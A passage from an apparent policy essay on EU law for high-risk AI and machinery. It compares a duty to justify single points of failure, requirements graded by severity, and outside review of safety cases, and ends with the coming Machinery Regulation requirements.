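Criminal law may be more lenient. PYMNTS's *Criminal Negligence and Acceptable Risk in the EU’s AI Act* describes a "margin of tolerance" within which operators who followed established precautions are not criminally liable for general negligence if harm still occurs. The limits of that margin are as unclear as the meaning of "acceptable" in the AI Act.

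People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, which makes it hard to judge the earlier decision fairly. Accepting a miss rate of 1 in 100 can look reckless once a town has fallen ill. One proposed solution is to borrow the business judgment rule from company law, under which courts mainly review whether managers were informed and acted in good faith. This would protect developers who made a careful decision and had bad luck, but it would also reward good paperwork, which a company can produce even for a bad design.

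### Between a ban and full discretion

A rule could limit single points of failure and still leave room for different designs. The weakest version would require developers to justify each one. They would list every component, person, supplier and assumption whose failure alone defeats a safety function, and either add a second means of performing that function or explain why they did not. American aviation rules already require something similar for hidden failures, where a manufacturer must show that further fault tolerance is impractical. A duty to justify would cost little and suit new technology, but it would not catch a common cause of failure that nobody had thought of, and a regulator might accept weak explanations.

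A stricter rule would depend on the severity of the possible harm, as rules for aircraft and industrial equipment do. For example, a developer could accept a single point of failure if the worst outcome were a bruise, would have to justify it if someone could be seriously injured, and could not have one if people could die. This would take the most important decisions away from the developer. But developers would have a reason to underrate the severity, as Boeing did with MCAS on the 737 MAX. There is also little agreement on how to grade harm from AI. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale.

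The third option is outside review of the developer's safety case. A reviewer can challenge a severity rating or question whether two channels are independent better than any checklist can. The AI Act already uses outside review for some products covered by other EU safety laws. Some of those laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under the Act, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

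Outside review needs enough qualified reviewers. The 2026 amendments introduced codes for the kinds of AI that an assessment body may review, including one for image and video data and one for emerging technologies such as agents. The codes should prevent a specialist in one field from approving a system in another, but they also reduce the number of bodies available to review each kind of AI. Reviewers paid by the developer may hesitate to reject its product.

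Companies can separate some of these roles internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies that sign the Code must assign four responsibilities: oversight of risk, ownership of risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. A mistake is more likely to be noticed if the person who accepts a risk does not also check the evidence. But everyone works for the same company, so pressure to release a product on time could influence all of them.

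| Rule | Effect on a robot with one relay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to justify | The maker adds a second relay or explains why it did not | Weak explanations and unidentified failures |
| Requirement graded by severity | The maker must add a second relay because the arm can kill | The maker may underrate the severity |
| Outside review of a safety case | The reviewer can object before the robot goes on sale | Cost, delay and too few qualified reviewers |

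The three rules would work better together than separately. Every developer could be required to justify its single points of failure, but only developers whose systems could kill people would need outside review. The reviewer would check the severity rating first, because that is the rating the developer gains most from getting wrong.

The EU will soon have to write new rules of this kind for machines. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will become part of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write these requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on robustness. If the Commission only copies the sentence saying that robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, the new rules will add no duty to provide a backup.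 A duty to justify each single point of failure would go further and would fit the regulation's existing rule that a fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation.
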